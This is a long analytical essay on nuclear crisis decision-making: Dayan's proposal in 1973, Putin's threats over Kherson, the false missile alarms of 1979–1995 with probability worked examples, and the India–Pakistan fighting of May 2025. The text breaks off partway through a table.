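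Israeli leaders had misjudged what the enemy wanted. According to *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair* (Raz, 2014), Egypt planned to take a strip about ten kilometers deep along the canal and stop there. Raz adds that Israeli leaders knew this, which is hard to reconcile with what they said on 7 October. Colby and colleagues more plausibly think Israel did not know the limits of Egypt's plan clearly or confidently. Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, reportedly told an Israeli minister in 1977 that he had never intended to go deeper because "he knew what Israel had". If that is true, Israel's nuclear weapons were already limiting the war when Dayan proposed displaying them.

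### The proposal at the door

The minutes stop at 4:20 that afternoon, when most of the staff left the room. The fullest account of what followed comes from Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to Yisrael Galili, one of the ministers at the meeting. Cohen recorded the account a few months before Azaryahu died (*Interview with Arnan 'Sini' Azaryahu by Avner Cohen*, 2008).

Azaryahu was waiting in the corridor for Galili when Shalheveth Freier, the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, arrived. Galili later told Azaryahu over a meal what had happened inside. As the ministers were about to leave, Dayan said he had forgotten something important. He argued that they should prepare a nuclear demonstration because they had little time and "not many alternatives". The preparations could take half a day, he said, so if Meir let Freier begin immediately, she could order a demonstration later and have it within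 minutes.

Allon and Galili objected strongly. They said reserve units were on their way to the Golan and would soon change the balance there, and that nobody should panic. Meir told Dayan, "Forget it." Dayan accepted her decision but said he was not convinced. Galili then went back to make sure Meir gave Freier the same answer in person, in case Dayan forgot to tell him.

Dayan had asked only for preparations, which in principle would have given Meir one more option without committing her to anything, much as Kaysen's raid would have done for Kennedy. Galili and Allon evidently thought preparing a demonstration would bring nuclear use closer. Cohen explains that they believed the weapons existed only to deter, while Dayan reportedly thought Israel might use them on the battlefield in an extreme emergency. The half-day delay that Dayan wanted to remove was also a safeguard because it would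 have given the ministers time to change their minds.

Nobody knows what the demonstration would have involved. Cohen guesses that Israel had between ten and twenty bombs, probably stored unassembled, and that Dayan had in mind an explosion high above empty desert in Egypt or Syria, visible from Cairo or Damascus. In an earlier interview, which Raz quotes, Azaryahu spoke more loosely of "threats or a test explosion or the like".

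### How far to trust the story

Azaryahu was 91 when Cohen filmed him, and he was repeating what Galili had told him 35 years earlier. He could not remember the date of the meeting. Cohen worked out that it was 7 October, but earlier versions based on Azaryahu's recollections put it on the night of 8 October or on the 9th. If Dayan spoke on the 7th, he was considering a nuclear demonstration before Israel had tried its main conventional option, a counterattack in Sinai that failed on the 8th. Azaryahu also remembered the ministers discussing whether to send Haim Bar-Lev, a former chief of staff, to the northern front, but the minutes show that they discussed this at another meeting.

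Historians can compare his story with many documents. The Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973* describes released records, including transcripts of the war cabinet's consultations and the diary of the head of Meir's bureau. The minutes of 7 October do not mention the proposal, but Dayan is unlikely to have raised it while someone was taking notes.

The best support comes from Bar-Lev's notes, which his son made public in 2013. Bar-Lev wrote that, according to Meir, Dayan had advised withdrawing on the Golan and to the mountain passes in Sinai, and using "non-conventional means" if that did not help. This account is also second-hand, but it came from Meir, while Azaryahu's came from Galili. Together they make it probable that Dayan raised the nuclear option and Meir turned it down, but they are too thin to establish Dayan's exact words. If Bar-Lev recorded the advice correctly,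 Dayan wanted to try retreat before nuclear weapons even at his most pessimistic.

A more dramatic story has circulated since 1976, when *Time* reported that Meir had let Dayan assemble 13 atomic bombs. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in *The Samson Option* (1991) that the ministers had armed the weapons on 8 October and used the alert to blackmail Washington into sending arms. *Time* and Hersh both relied on unnamed sources. The claim of a nuclear alert still appears in reference material, such as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Yom Kippur War* (2022), which says that the prime minister put nuclear aircraft and missiles on high alert three days into the war.

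Colby and colleagues spent almost a year looking for evidence of this in open and classified American archives and found no document that supported it. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, and his deputy on the National Security Council, Brent Scowcroft, rejected the story. Only one American official, William Quandt of the council's staff, remembered an intelligence report that Israel had raised the readiness of its Jericho missiles in the first days of the war, but he did not know what warheads they carried.

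Colby and colleagues conclude from this that Israel probably took some precautionary steps with its nuclear forces, without meaning to send a signal, and that the steps had no effect on American decisions. Raz thinks there was no alert during those days and that Quandt confused two events. On 17 October, after an American satellite had found Soviet Scud missiles in Egypt, Israel's chief of staff ordered a Jericho battery into the open.

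Raz may be right, but crews would normally check their missiles in wartime. Shimon Peres, a founder of Israel's nuclear program, conceded there might have been "an operational check". Still, "probably" seems a little strong for a conclusion that rests so heavily on one man's memory of a report nobody has found. The evidence for an alert ordered by Meir is far weaker, and there is almost none for blackmail.

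### What Israel did instead

On 8 October the counterattack in Sinai failed with very heavy tank losses. The head of the air force had warned that at the current rate of losses, Israel would run out of effective air power within a week. Yet the next morning Dayan told Meir, "Golda, we will not be destroyed." She replied that it would still "cost us terribly". The Israel State Archives' *Extract from a meeting in Golda Meir's bureau, 9 October 1973* (2021) shows the ministers planning to bomb Damascus and discussing how to get American tanks and aircraft.

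At the same meeting, Meir suggested flying secretly to Washington for 24 hours to appeal to President Nixon. When she asked whether the idea was completely insane, Dayan said that it was, but that it needed to be done. That morning Kissinger told senior American officials that the Israelis "are desperate and they want help", according to minutes released by the CIA (1973). He found Meir's request "unusual for just 100 tanks", according to a copy of the same minutes at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Colby and colleagues think this proposed visit, which would have put Nixon under great pressure, was the "blackmail" that Kissinger mentioned in his memoirs.

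According to Samet's *October 1973*, the Israeli ambassador also told Kissinger that Israel had lost 500 tanks, which Kissinger could hardly believe. Later that day Kissinger promised that the United States would replace all of Israel's tank and aircraft losses. The main airlift did not begin until 13 October, but according to JTA, a Jewish news agency, the promise immediately let Israel commit hundreds of tanks and aircraft that it had been holding back in case of later losses.

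The promise also addressed what Dayan said he feared most in a transcript of 7 October published by Israel Hayom (2019), that Israel would eventually be "left without enough weapons to defend itself". Once Israel's leaders could count on replacements, they could risk the equipment they already had. By the final ceasefire on 25 October, Israeli artillery had shelled the outskirts of Damascus, and Israeli troops had surrounded an Egyptian army near the canal.

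### Russia's retreats in the autumn of 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and held about a fifth of the country by the summer. In September, its thinly held lines in the northeastern Kharkiv region collapsed within days. In the south, Ukrainian forces were closing in on Kherson, the only regional capital Russia had captured since the invasion. The city lies on the west bank of the Dnipro River, and Ukrainian rockets had damaged the bridges that supplied the Russian troops there.

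President Vladimir Putin responded by calling up reservists, claiming more territory and making nuclear threats. The order of events matters for judging what influenced him.

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 September | Ukraine begins its offensive in the Kharkiv region |
| 16 September | Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi tells Putin publicly that this is not a time for war |
| 21 September | Putin orders a mobilization of 300,000 reservists and says Russia will use all available means to defend its territory: "This is not a bluff" |
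| 25 September | Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, warns of "catastrophic consequences" if Russia uses nuclear weapons |
| 30 September | Putin annexes four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson, none of which Russia fully controls |
| 1 October | Russian troops abandon Lyman, a town in one of the annexed regions |
| 6 October | President Biden says the nuclear danger is the greatest since the Cuban missile crisis |
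| 23 October | Sergei Shoigu, the Russian defense minister, tells Western ministers that Ukraine may use a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material |
| 26 October | India's defense minister tells Shoigu that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons |
| 27 October | Putin says that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense |
| 4 November | Chinese President Xi Jinping publicly opposes the use or threat of nuclear weapons in the war |
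| 9 to 11 November | Russia withdraws from Kherson |
| 14 November | William Burns, the director of the CIA, warns his Russian counterpart in Ankara against nuclear use |

Russia's published nuclear policy allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the existence of the state. Putin seemed to set a lower threshold when he referred to defending territory. After the annexations, Ukrainian attacks on the annexed regions were, by his account, attacks on Russia itself.

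### American estimates and Russian deliberations

David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in March 2024 that the CIA had thought the chance of Russian nuclear use might rise to 50 percent or more if Ukrainian forces broke through the Russian lines in the south and looked able to retake Crimea. Bob Woodward's book *War*, published later that year, also gives a figure of 50 percent.

The 50 percent estimate Sanger reported applied only if the Russian lines in the south collapsed. Writers often repeat it without that condition, as if Washington had thought nuclear use as likely as not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a collapse was 20 percent and the chance of nuclear use without one was 1 percent. The overall chance of nuclear use would then be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 11 percent. Since the lines did not collapse, the fact that Russia did not use nuclear weapons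 is very little evidence about whether the CIA was right.

Outsiders know almost nothing about what Russian leaders said to each other. In November 2022 *The New York Times* reported, citing American officials, that senior Russian officers had discussed when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Putin reportedly did not take part. The American officials had seen no sign that Russia was moving nuclear weapons into position. No Russian minutes have appeared, and no participant has given a public account like Azaryahu's.

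The rest of the evidence is mostly American inference from Putin's speeches, the battlefield and intelligence that outsiders cannot check. Burns said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of nuclear use in autumn 2022. American intelligence had correctly predicted the invasion, which is some reason to take its assessment seriously. But predicting an invasion from troops massed at a border is easier than predicting how Putin would respond to a defeat that had not happened.

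American officials told CNN's Jim Sciutto that pressure from China and India had helped dissuade Putin. The public record supports this only weakly. Modi's best-known remark came five days before Putin's threat and was about the war in general. Xi's statement came a week after Putin said that a nuclear strike would make no sense. Private messages may have reached Moscow earlier, and Putin had a strong reason to listen because China and India were his two largest oil customers. But Washington had urged other governments to speak to Moscow, so the officials were also judging their own diplomacy.

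### Retreat from land that Putin had called Russian

Putin clearly saw some conventional alternatives, because he used them. He had ordered the mobilization before the situation in Kherson became critical, and from 10 October Russia attacked Ukraine's power grid with missiles and drones. On 18 October General Sergei Surovikin, the new commander in Ukraine, said on television that Kherson might require difficult decisions, so retreat was evidently under discussion about three weeks before it happened.

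By its own count, Russia then withdrew about 30,000 troops across the Dnipro, and it used the river as a defensive line. It gave up Kherson less than six weeks after Putin had declared the city part of Russia forever. Surovikin recommended the withdrawal on television and Shoigu approved it, while Putin stayed out of sight. This probably made the humiliation easier for him to accept. A nuclear weapon would not have solved the garrison's main problem, which was getting supplies across the river.

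The garrison could still leave in November, but the result might have been different if Ukrainian forces had trapped it. Putin would then have had to choose between losing a large part of his army and escalating in some way. Sciutto's sources regarded this situation as a possible trigger for nuclear use.

### Does conventional defeat lead to first use?

Nuclear-armed states facing conventional defeat do not always use nuclear weapons. Israel in 1973 and Russia in 2022 both suffered serious defeats without using them. So did the United States in Korea in the winter of 1950, when Chinese forces drove its army south, though its survival was not at stake.

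A weaker version, that defeat makes first use considerably more likely, is much harder to test. If the chance of first use had been 30 percent in each crisis, there would still have been a 49 percent chance of no first use in either, so two cases can't rule out even a high risk. Neither country reached the kind of defeat that people feared most. Israeli reserves stopped the Syrians before they reached the Galilee, and the Russian army escaped from Kherson.

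Both leaders also had reasons for restraint that had little to do with their conventional options. Israel had promised not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and American tolerance of its nuclear program depended on that promise. A nuclear demonstration could have lost Meir the American help she wanted. Putin faced American threats of retaliation and the likely loss of Chinese and Indian goodwill. But these risks would probably have mattered less to a leader who thought the only alternative was destruction. Allon and Galili won the argument on 7 October by pointing out that Meir could wait for the reserves.

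Cohen and Raz disagree about whether Dayan was desperate. Cohen calls the proposal "a declaration of despair" and attributes it to Dayan's shock. Raz notes that Dayan had long wanted Israel to rely openly on nuclear deterrence, so the proposal fitted his normal views. Both could be right, since stress may have led Dayan to return to an old idea. The proposal would have become a threat only if Israel had carried out the demonstration or announced that it could, and as far as the reliable evidence shows, it did neither.

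Putin's threats look more like bargaining. He made them in public, timed them to go with the mobilization and the annexations, and had an obvious interest in frightening Western governments out of sending more weapons. Annexing the land made the threats stronger because he would lose more by giving it up. Loss aversion should have made him even more reluctant to retreat, yet he withdrew his troops from Kherson without carrying out the threat, so he had not committed himself to using nuclear weapons.

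Bluffing explains the reported conversations among Russian officers less well, since there is no point in bluffing in private. The conversations may have been routine planning, or the officers may have expected the Americans to be listening. The officers could also have been seriously preparing for a defeat from which their troops could not retreat.

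## False missile warnings from 1979 to 1995

In 1973 Golda Meir could wait for Israel's reserves, and in 2022 Putin had weeks to decide whether to leave Kherson. A president told that missiles are coming may have only minutes, and the report may be wrong. American warning systems showed nonexistent Soviet attacks in November 1979 and June 1980. A Soviet system reported a nonexistent American attack in September 1983, and in January 1995 Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile. Nobody fired in any of the four cases, and all became famous as near misses, but popular retellings often add alerts and decisions for which there is little evidence.

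### How launch on warning limits the choice

Missiles in silos cannot move, and the enemy knows where they are. Under launch on warning, a government that believes its missiles are under attack fires them before the enemy's warheads arrive, relying entirely on its sensors. American planners added this option to their war plans in the late 1970s as "launch under attack", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

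A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes of warning. The president would have had much less time to decide, because officers first had to check the report and reach him, and his order then had to reach the missile crews in time. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that Carter would have three to seven minutes. Hart and Goldwater (1980) told the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that missiles from submarines near the coast would arrive sooner and could destroy many of the radars and command posts.

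A few minutes may be enough to order a prepared attack or decide to wait, but not to negotiate with Moscow or plan a smaller response. Waiting is also hard to choose, because the president expects to lose the missiles in their silos if he does nothing. But if he launches them and the warning turns out to be false, he cannot call them back.

The American system checked every warning in two steps. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and radars on the ground later tracked the missile. A heat source that triggered a false warning from a satellite would not normally trigger one from a radar. Officers held a "missile display conference" to discuss anything suspicious. If they still saw a possible threat, they called a "threat assessment conference" with more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The highest level was a "missile attack conference", which included the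 president. Hart and Goldwater count 147 display conferences about possible threats and four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

### Test data on live screens in November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. The data came from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the joint American and Canadian headquarters for missile warning. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a report (Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*).

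NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching. The Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received data directly from some sensors, and within a minute their officers noticed that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. A threat assessment conference ruled out an attack in less than six minutes, so nobody called the conference that would have included Carter.

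NORAD was testing software with a simulated attack, which somehow reached the live display. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test should have run on an off-line backup system. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, an account people still repeat but the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

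Many accounts also exaggerate the response. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says bomber crews boarded their planes. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft or other nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. NORAD did send up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Brown wanted to reassure Carter, but he probably wasn't hiding a bomber alert in November, since he openly reported one the following June.

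Accounts of NORAD's conclusion also conflict. A National Security Archive headline says NORAD decided after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that after eight minutes NORAD was confident there was no attack, which fits Brown's report much better.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried about press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about it. The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

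### The faulty chip of June 1980

Seven months later, the Pentagon blamed a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. Each message's count of attacking missiles normally contained only zeros, but the chip randomly changed some of them to 2s.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, screens at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, seconds later, 200. The command's duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter, adds that the Pentagon's screens later showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

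Officers had several reasons to doubt the warning. No satellite or radar had detected a launch, command posts' screens showed different numbers, and the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack. NORAD's own screens looked normal because their data came by another route, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else. Hart and Goldwater write that all the command posts recognized the error within minutes. Still, the threat assessment conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display, and by then the Pacific Command's airborne command post had taken off. Carter read a fact sheet about the incident two days later, according to a memorandum released by the National Security Archive.

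On 6 June NORAD ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again. After that, under most conditions, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who had worked for Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to retaliate. He did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. Odom called again a minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, and said that other warning systems showed no launches.

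The call more likely came on 3 June 1980, the date given by Kimball and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, than in November 1979. Most writers choose November because Gates mentions exercise tapes. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., while the June alarm came in the middle of the night. The figure of 2,200 also looks like the output of a chip that produced random 2s. Brown did not mention the call in either report to Carter, so the dramatic details rest on Brzezinski's account to Gates. If they are right, Brzezinski had decided on retaliation before anyone had confirmed an attack.

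Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the computers' mistakes. But they wondered whether officers searching for the source of false data could have dealt with a real attack if one had followed. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Congress's auditors later blamed poor management and inadequate computers, not just the chip (GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*).

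The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officials were too confident in their human safeguards. He argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if the false data had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. On 14 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviets had launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. One missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, Odom (1980) reported to Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. If the chip had failed that night, officers could not have dismissed the false displays on the grounds that no sensor had detected a launch.

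### What a second sensor is worth

A simple calculation shows why the direct sensor data mattered. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. In 100 million days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms. After one alarm, the chance of a real attack is therefore 990 out of roughly 101,000, or about 1%. An officer who remembered only that the sensor catches 99% of attacks could easily think the chance was much higher.

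A second sensor that is equally accurate, and whose errors are independent of the first's, would confirm about 980 of the 990 real attacks but only about 100 of the 100,000 false alarms. If both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is 980 out of 1,080, or about 91%. If the second sensor detects nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.

The second report usually arrives later. Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning of land-based missiles, but the older radars in the north gave only about 15. In this example, a president who had to decide before the radar report arrived would be acting on a 1% chance that the attack was real. Ten or fifteen minutes later, he would know whether it was very likely real or almost certainly a false alarm.

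*SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes a similar false warning from the day it was written, 3 October 1979. One of three radars on the West Coast reported with "high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. Odom joined the conference call with four or five minutes left. No second radar confirmed the track, so the duty officer decided not to bring in Brzezinski and Brown, although the rules technically required it. The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom noted that he could have put Carter on the line instantly, but only with data too uncertain for a confident decision.

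A second sensor helps much less if it shares errors with the first. If one in ten false alarms affects both sensors, they will produce about 10,000 false double alarms in the same 100 million days, and the chance that a double alarm is real drops from 91% to about 9%. If they share every error, that chance stays at about 1%. In June 1980 several command posts had missiles on their screens, but all the false data came from NORAD, so the extra screens were not independent confirmation. The same problem could arise with AI in early warning. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that errors could spread across connected systems.

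The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm:

| Chance of attack that day | After one alarm | If a second sensor agrees | If a second sensor detects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 9% |

An alarm that officers could safely doubt on a quiet day would be much more believable in a crisis. But nobody knows the true chance of an attack before the alarm, and a frightened leader may greatly overestimate it. The assumed false-alarm rate is also optimistically low. In the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater examined, officers called a threat assessment conference about once every 137 days.

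### Stanislav Petrov and the tensions of 1983

Relations between Washington and Moscow were very poor in the autumn of 1983, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). His computers reported that a satellite had detected the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Sunlight on high clouds had caused the false alarm, according to UPI (2019).

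Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he did not trust the satellites, and that the Americans would have started a war with a barrage of missiles rather than five. Ground radars would have detected real missiles some minutes later, and Physics Today notes that they showed nothing unusual. But Petrov made his judgment before the radars could show whether the missiles were real.

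Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, disputes the popular account in which Petrov saved the world by preventing a Soviet launch. On his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), he argues that the Soviet Union did not have a launch-on-warning policy. It had built its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. In the 1980s it was also preparing to fire while an attack was still under way, but only after the first warheads had exploded on Soviet soil.

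The decision was also not Petrov's to make. The computers automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, and at least three levels above him had to assess it, ending with the General Staff. Podvig thinks one of them would have recognized the error. At worst, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate but did not launch them.

This makes the popular version unlikely, though Podvig is reasoning from how the system was supposed to work. He acknowledges that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or kept silent. Petrov's superiors would then have had to find the error themselves, in a year when many of them may have thought an attack was possible.

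In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that practiced the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviets suspended air traffic during the exercise and put their forces on higher readiness until it ended, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*. Some historians describe the Soviet reaction as the most dangerous moment since the Cuban missile crisis, while others doubt that Soviet leaders ever thought an attack was imminent. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that relations may have been "on a hair trigger" (The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015)).

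Soviet leaders could have taken those steps because they expected an attack, or as a precaution during a large enemy exercise. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive show that senior figures in the military, intelligence services and Politburo feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees". The fear was therefore probably real, but it is much harder to judge how strongly it was felt by the few men who could have ordered a nuclear attack. An alarm like Petrov's would have been more dangerous during those days than in a calmer year.

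### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Andøya, off Norway's northwest coast, to study the northern lights. It reached a height of 1,453 kilometers, according to EUCOM, the American military command in Europe. Russian radars detected it soon after launch. Its path resembled that of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. Such a missile could have exploded high above Russia to blind its radars before a larger attack.

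Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators. Norway could not give an exact time because the scientists had to wait for suitable weather. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects Western and Russian accounts of what followed. Russian officers kept tracking the rocket and saw within minutes that it was heading toward Spitsbergen, an Arctic island, not Russia. It fell into the sea 24 minutes after launch (Smithsonian Magazine).

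The next day, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his "black suitcase", the briefcase that connects the president to the nuclear command system, for the first time. He said he had immediately spoken to the defense minister and the generals and followed the rocket's path. Western writers have added to his account. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase* says that Russian submarines scrambled and that Yeltsin decided to stand down. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control advocate, wrote that Yeltsin's senior officers were believed to have told him he had to launch.

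There is little evidence that Yeltsin faced such a choice. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert reached the briefcase but reportedly not the crews at the missile bases. Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin that day, and he finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. Russia's war in Chechnya was going badly, so Yeltsin had a reason to remind the world of his nuclear weapons. R. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told Congress in 1996 that the rocket had caused "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert" (Atomic Heritage Foundation).

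Russia has never officially disclosed the details, so Podvig may be wrong about the briefcase. But he also argues that the Russian system was not designed to fire in response to one missile, and that the normal procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. In that case, Yeltsin would not have had to overrule anyone to wait, even if he did open the briefcase.

### For and against launch on warning

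Supporters of launch on warning argue that it deters an attack on land-based missiles. An enemy who expects the missiles to be launched before his warheads arrive has little reason to attack the silos. If he thinks a president will wait, he may hope to destroy hundreds of missiles on the ground. Some supporters also think the danger of false alarms is exaggerated. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, uses Hart and Goldwater's findings to dispute the claim that false warnings nearly led to war.

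Critics, some of whom want to end launch on warning, reply that the United States does not need its silos to retaliate. An enemy cannot count on destroying the submarines at sea, so a president could wait for the attack to end and still respond with enormous force. Firing early would not stop the warheads already in flight. It would save some of the roughly 400 missiles now in U.S. silos, but if the alarm were false it would start a nuclear war. In the calculation above, even a president who fired only when two independent sensors agreed would be wrong about one time in eleven.

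The submarines solve the problem only if someone can still give them an order. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that after the first explosions, the country would depend mostly on airborne command posts that had taken off in time. A president who expects to be dead or unable to communicate within minutes may not wait, even if he knows the submarines will survive.

The Soviet Union had the same fear, and in the 1980s it developed Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership. If nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and contact with the leaders had been lost, a few officers in a bunker could have sent launch orders to the missiles. Soviet leaders who trusted Perimeter had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, but they would have left the decision to retaliate to officers cut off from Moscow, as Savitsky was in 1962.

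Part of the deterrent effect might survive without launch on warning. As long as the missiles could launch quickly, an enemy could not be certain that a president would keep to a policy of waiting. But the president would still need advisers who treated waiting as a real option, and Brzezinski apparently did not when he thought 2,200 missiles were on their way.

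## India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan share a border, so their leaders would have far less warning of a nuclear attack than Carter or Yeltsin would have had. Yet in May 2025 the two countries fired missiles and drones at each other for four days and stopped without using nuclear weapons. Both had conventional weapons that could strike deep inside the other country, so neither had to choose between doing nothing and nuclear war. Analysts disagree about whether these weapons helped the two sides stop or made the fighting start more easily and move faster.

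### Red lines and flight times

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that India has 190 nuclear warheads and Pakistan 170, according to Republic World's *India Targeted Pakistani Air and Missile Bases Linked to Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure* (2026). India says it will not use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan does not rule out first use because it wants India, which has larger conventional forces, to fear that an invasion could end in nuclear war. Pakistan also has short-range, low-yield weapons for use against an invading army, which give it a limited nuclear option.

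Pakistan keeps its threshold for using nuclear weapons vague. The BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* lists four red lines that Khalid Kidwai, who ran the staff of Pakistan's nuclear command body, named in 2001: major territorial loss, destruction of key military assets, economic strangulation and political destabilization. In 2002 President Pervez Musharraf said Pakistan would use the weapons only if its existence as a state was at stake. The vagueness may make India more careful, but India could also cross a red line without knowing it.

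A ballistic missile could cover the roughly 690 kilometers between New Delhi and Islamabad in a little over six minutes, compared with about 30 for a Soviet land-based missile aimed at the United States. This estimate uses the formula √(2*R*/*g*), which gives the approximate flight time in seconds on the most efficient path over a short distance, where *R* is the range in meters and *g* is 9.8 m/s². For 690 kilometers, the result is 375 seconds. The formula ignores air resistance and the time the motor burns, but a more exact figure would not give a leader much longer. India's BrahMos cruise missile, which flies at nearly three times the speed of sound, needs five or six minutes to cover 300 kilometers, while a small propeller drone would take hours.

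On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead, crashed near the town of Mian Channu and killed nobody. Pakistan's military said the missile had been over its territory for less than four minutes. India took two days to admit the launch publicly, blamed a technical malfunction, and later dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation but did not fire back.

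Having conventional missiles did not force Pakistan to retaliate in 2022. But waiting was fairly easy then, because the countries were not fighting and the single missile had already landed. In May 2025, Pakistani officers would have had little reason to think a BrahMos was an accident.

### From Pahalgam to the ceasefire

Christopher Clary, an American political scientist, reconstructs the conflict in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist site near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and the next day suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus river system between them. Pakistan replied that it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war.

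Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups. Two were deeper in Pakistan's Punjab province than any target India had attacked since the 1971 war. India avoided military targets and described the strikes as "focused, measured, and non-escalatory". Within hours, Pakistan had apparently shot down several Indian aircraft. Clary thinks the fighting could have ended there, with India having punished Pakistan and suffered losses in return.

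Instead, Pakistan apparently sent drones against Indian cities and bases that night, and India attacked Pakistani air-defense radars with drones the next morning. Both repeated these attacks the following night. In Kashmir, artillery and small-arms fire killed more than 50 people over the four days, possibly most of the conflict's dead.

On 8 May, Vice President J.D. Vance called the war "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after officials received what CNN called "alarming intelligence", he phoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. The officials did not reveal what the intelligence showed. Clary suggests Pakistan may have been preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear forces.

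The heaviest fighting came that night. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles and larger drones, and India struck at least 11 military sites, including Nur Khan air base near Islamabad, which it hit at about 3 a.m. Indian time. At about 8 a.m. on 10 May, Reuters reported, citing Pakistan's military, that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. By 11 a.m. the defense minister, Khawaja Asif, had said that no meeting was scheduled.

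Meanwhile, Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and to India's foreign minister. Pakistan's director general of military operations tried to reach his Indian counterpart on a hotline. The two officers agreed on a ceasefire at 3:30 p.m., and President Trump announced it two hours later.

The governments dispute much of this. The last column of the table follows Clary.

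| Question | India | Pakistan | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
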